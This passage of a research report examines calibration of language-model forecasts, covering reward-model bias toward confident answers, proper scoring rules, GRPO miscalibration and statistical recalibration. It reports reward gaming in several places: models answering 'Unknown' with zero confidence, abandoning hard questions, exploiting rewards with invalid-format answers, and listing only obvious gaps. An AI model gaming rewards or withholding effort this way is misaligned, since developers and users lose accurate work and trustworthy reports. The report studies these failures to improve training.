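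Having the model assess each document separately can also help. Lu and Zhang had their small model make one forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and took the median. This improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the improvement to removing the model's tendency to give higher probabilities when it reads more articles at once. If the same effect occurred in company assessments, a firm would look better for uploading more documents, but researchers would have to test that on company files.

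### Quoted evidence for each requirement

For a compliance assessment, the most promising procedure may be to have the model take one requirement at a time. It would state the requirement, then either quote the passage that satisfies it and give a verdict, or report that it found no evidence. In the hypothetical audit, the manager would get 20 entries and could see whether the model had skipped a requirement. A program could also check that every quotation appears in the firm's documents.

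Evidence supports parts of this procedure. When Marino and colleagues withheld the text of the law, GPT-4o's absolute error rose from 0.558 to 0.717 and its agreement with the experts fell from 0.775 to 0.654, which supports including the exact requirement in the prompt. The Austrian bank's loan checker also went rule by rule and caught most of the known exceptions. But fixed rules had mixed effects in the GDPR and AI Act tests, so dividing a judgment into steps doesn't always improve it.

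None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring a quotation. This rule should expose invented evidence, but a real quotation can still be irrelevant or describe a policy that staff ignore. The rule could also create false alarms if a policy meets a requirement in words that the model doesn't recognize. A proper test would give the same model the same files with and without the rule, and count the gaps it missed and the gaps it wrongly reported.

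## Training and statistical recalibration as corrections

Some training rewards encourage overconfidence, and others teach a model to state probabilities it can justify. Only someone who trains the model can change these rewards, though anyone can change a prompt. A manager who can't retrain a model can still correct its probabilities, given a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes.

### How preference training can reward confidence

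Many assistants learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so it learns to exploit any mistake in the scoring.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models score an answer higher just because it states high confidence. They took pairs of better and worse answers and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even if the answer was the worse one of its original pair. Models also stated high confidence more often after preference training than before it.

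One of the fixes that Leng and colleagues propose adjusts the reward as follows:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

Here *r* is the answer's score without its confidence statement, *a* is a running average of recent scores and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 gets 3.8 with 90% confidence and 2.2 with 10%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 with 90% confidence and 1.8 with 10%. Higher confidence now raises the score only when the answer is better than average. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, this method reduced a Llama model's calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046 without lowering its accuracy.

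Ordinary preference training lowered the same Llama model's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, probably because a model that is nearly always confident becomes better calibrated when more of its answers are right.

A reward for confidence would favor "this firm will certainly fail" as much as "this firm will certainly pass," so it is not a reward for optimism. OptimismBench compared base and chat models and likewise found no common direction of change across companies' training methods.

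### Rewards for correct answers

Developers also train models on questions with checkable answers, typically with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not encourage a model to express doubt, because a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared it with a reward that also subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs.

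| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration error of 0.37 is what a model would get if it always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. The combined reward almost eliminated this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks, where the calibration error was still 0.21.

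*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a different approach. Its example method trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because the two goals can conflict.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

The squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Take again a firm with a 60% chance of passing its audit. The expected squared error is

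- for an answer of 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- for an answer of 80%: 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28

The bolder answer scores better if the firm passes, but it loses more if the firm fails. For a true probability *p* and an answer *q*, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and the true probability were 60%, an answer of 60% would have an average penalty of 0.48 and an answer of 100% only 0.40, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

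A proper scoring rule can still fail if the model can choose the answers its confidence is scored on. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions using only the squared error of its confidence as the reward. Its accuracy fell to almost zero. A model can get a perfect score under this rule by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence, because the answer is wrong, as it predicted.

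Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes this. If a model reports its true chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises as its answers improve. But if the penalty for miscalibration is doubled, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 50%. Giving up yields a reward of 0, so the model does better by abandoning hard questions. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 21.0% with a correctness-only reward to 9.6% with the doubled penalty.

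A model that lists an organization's gaps chooses what to report. If its developers score only its confidence in the gaps it lists, the safest answer is a short list of obvious gaps. A model that forecasts whether a firm will pass can't avoid the question this way, because someone else chose the event to forecast.

The training algorithm can also cancel the benefit of a well-designed reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The standard version divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

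Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast's squared error is 0.08 lower if the event happens and 0.32 higher if it doesn't, so the 70% forecast is better by 0.04 on average. But dividing by the standard deviation gives both differences the same weight, regardless of their size. Because the 90% forecast scores better seven times out of ten, the algorithm reinforces the exaggerated answer.

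When Bereket and Leskovec trained a model to predict the results of gene experiments, standard GRPO gave a calibration error of 0.292. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards reduced the error to 0.036, with almost no change in accuracy. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every forecast above 50% toward 99% and every forecast below 50% toward 1%. This fault makes a model too optimistic on average if companies' projects usually succeed, and too pessimistic if they usually fail.

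### Training on events that have been settled

*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to assessing organizations. American public companies must describe their risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they rarely say how likely those risks are. Turtel and colleagues used a language model to turn the descriptions into 6,109 questions with deadlines, such as whether a betting company would report that a state law had ended its operations there. The same model then read later filings to determine the answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,609 of the questions, using the Brier score as the reward, and tested it on the other 500.

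| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.238 | 0.142 |
| Constant base rate | 0.224 | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 0.199 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.029 |

Training turned a model that was worse than the base rate into one with almost the same Brier score as GPT-5. Since GPT-5 reached that score despite poorer calibration, it was probably slightly better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, and statistical recalibration might have improved GPT-5's forecasts. Training helped most with clear events, such as strategic transactions and operational disruptions, and did not help with questions about revenue.

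The results don't show whether the forecasts were too favorable. Some questions concerned good or neutral news, such as a new plan to buy back shares. The method could also make the model more optimistic, because it counted a risk as having happened only if the company disclosed it. If some companies leave bad news out of their filings, a model trained this way will underestimate the underlying risks.

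Prediction markets provide outcomes that don't depend on a company's own account. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions while it searched for evidence itself. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of test questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an older frontier model. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those on which the market was still between 10% and 90%. Even so, better calibration alone did not make the forecasts useful.

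Other projects also report that trained models can compete with larger ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that an ensemble of a small trained model beat the leading reasoning models of the time in accuracy and calibration. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that a model trained on about 10,000 questions slightly outperformed frontier models.

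A single outcome is a noisy training signal. If a firm with a 20% chance of passing does pass, training rewards the forecast that gave the highest probability of passing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that such rewards can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes the outcome. Luck averages out over many cases, which is one reason these projects need thousands of questions.

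### Training an agent to estimate its budget

For BAGEN, Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether it could finish a box-pushing puzzle within its budget and how many tokens it still needed. They first used supervised training, in which the model imitates correct estimates, and then reinforcement learning.

Supervised training alone raised the accuracy of the yes-or-no prediction from 25.5% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability but needed to learn how to express it. However, high accuracy can hide a bias toward one answer, since a model that always answered "impossible" would also score well if most attempts failed.

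Predicting the number of tokens still needed was harder. The model's ranges contained the true number 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both stages. Widening the ranges easily raises that figure. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide, more than 90% contained the true number, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%.

Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage failed. The model either called every task impossible or exploited the reward with answers in an invalid format. Even when training succeeded, models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when they moved between the puzzle and search questions. Results also varied by task. After training, the ranges contained the true amount 79% of the time for spending in the simulated firm, but never for software repairs.

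An imperfect warning can still save money. As described in the section on agents, stopping a run the first time the model predicted "impossible" saved tokens and only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks, even for models without special training. GPT-5.2 saved the most, 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but 6.6% of its predictions during successful runs were false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 saved 28%, with false-alarm rates of 2.8% and 2.2%.

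Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks at $10 each and 40 fail. If early stopping saves half the cost of the failures but also stops three tasks that would have succeeded, it saves about $200, so it is worthwhile only if a finished task is worth less than about $67.

### Correcting probabilities afterward

Recalibration leaves the model alone and changes its numbers. The usual method, Platt scaling, works with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

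corrected log-odds = A × original log-odds + B

Past forecasts and outcomes determine *A* and *B*. An *A* between 0 and 1 makes extreme forecasts more moderate, which corrects overconfidence. *B* moves all forecasts up or down, which corrects a tilt toward good or bad news. For example, with *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.4, a forecast of 90% becomes 82%, 50% becomes 60%, and 10% becomes 33%.

Fezzi applied Platt scaling to the forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed. Fezzi split the trials in two and corrected each half with a formula fitted to the other, to avoid testing a correction on the cases that produced it. The observed completion rate was 75.4%.

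| Model | Average forecast, before and after | Brier score, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% → 75.5% | 0.101 → 0.091 | 0.923 → 0.921 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% → 75.4% | 0.129 → 0.123 | 0.874 → 0.872 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% → 75.4% | 0.130 → 0.125 | 0.868 → 0.856 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% → 75.4% | 0.223 → 0.148 | 0.767 → 0.755 |

The correction removed the average pessimism of all four models. This accounts for nearly all of Claude's improvement, since eliminating an average error of 9.6 points lowers the Brier score by about 0.009. It accounts for less than a tenth of DeepSeek's improvement, most of which came from moderating its many forecasts of exactly 0 or 100.

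Recalibration did not make any model better at telling which trials would finish. Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order as long as *A* is positive, so it can't improve the AUC, which depends only on that order. DeepSeek's corrected forecasts were still much less accurate than Claude's uncorrected ones.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every 70% forecast. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator that can correct these forecasts differently depending on the question. A small language model reads the question and another model's forecast, then outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. The average of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain the calibrator is.

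A distribution centered on 60% can be narrow or wide. Yes-or-no outcomes are little help in choosing between the two, because both imply the same 60% chance. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator on the spread of human forecasts, or on how market prices had varied over time.

The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested on later ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Platt scaling, a simpler method, achieved most of that improvement, reaching 0.129. The calibrator also slightly improved the ranking of events, which Platt scaling can't do. Human forecasters did much better than either, scoring 0.061.

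The difference was larger on 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi, that were not used to train or fit any of the corrections. The table includes isotonic regression, a flexible method that replaces forecasts with observed frequencies while preserving the order of the forecasts.

| Correction | Qwen3-32B Brier score | Calibration error | Qwen3-8B Brier score | Calibration error |
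|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.251 | 0.148 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

Both standard methods made calibration worse than leaving the forecasts alone. A change in the base rate could produce this result. For example, a correction fitted to small firms that mostly fail their first audit would lower the model's forecasts of passing. The same correction would make accurate forecasts too pessimistic for large firms that are renewing a certificate and nearly always pass. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator performed better, but nobody has shown that it would work on company assessments, which differ from market questions much more than one market differs from another.

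### The records a correction needs

A company that wants to recalibrate a model's audit forecasts needs outcomes from many similar audits. If 60% of firms pass, the average forecast error over 20 audits has a standard error of about 11 percentage points from chance alone, so a model that is 10 points too optimistic would be hard to distinguish from a well-calibrated one. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 270 audits, more than most companies will ever have.

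Few organizations keep such records. Turtel and colleagues had to build theirs from public filings because hardly anyone labels disclosed risks with their outcomes. Flyvbjerg also lacked the records to calculate precise uplifts for IT projects.

The definition of the outcome also has to stay the same. When Fezzi counted a cancer trial as a failure only if it stopped because of poor results for the drug, the completion rate rose to 94.1%. None of the four models' original forecasts then beat a constant forecast, but all four models' forecasts did after Fezzi fitted a new correction. Likewise, a company can't use a correction fitted to "passes the audit" to adjust forecasts of "passes without a major finding."

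A new model needs a new correction, too. In the startup forecasts, one version of Gemini was too optimistic and two newer ones were too pessimistic, so a correction for the first would have made the others worse. Users may not know that the model has changed. Fezzi requested the same Gemini identifier in two collections a few days apart, but the second collection came from a newer model, whose rankings were noticeably better. A useful record therefore includes the exact model version and prompt as well as the forecast and outcome.

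Acting on the forecasts can also distort the record. If a company postpones every audit the model rates below 60%, it will never learn how those firms would have done. The forecasts for the remaining audits will also tend to be too optimistic, for the same reason the winning bridge estimates were.

### Gaps that no correction can restore

Even perfect recalibration changes only the numbers a model provides. In the first section's hypothetical audit, Model A put readiness at 75% when it was actually 60%. If the model had made the same error with hundreds of similar firms, recalibration could lower its estimate to 60%. The report would still list the same five gaps, one of them false, and omit the same four real gaps.

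A long record could suggest how many gaps a model has missed. If auditors usually find 8 gaps when Model A lists 5, the manager knows to keep looking. But the record can't show that this firm has never tested its backups. Finding that out takes another review, by a person or a model, of the firm's files and what its staff actually do.

Training could in principle improve a model's list of gaps by rewarding it for each real gap it finds and penalizing false alarms. Developers would need cases in which they know every gap, including those that earlier reviewers missed. If the answer key omits an organization's untested backups, for example, training penalizes the model for reporting them and so teaches it to leave them out.
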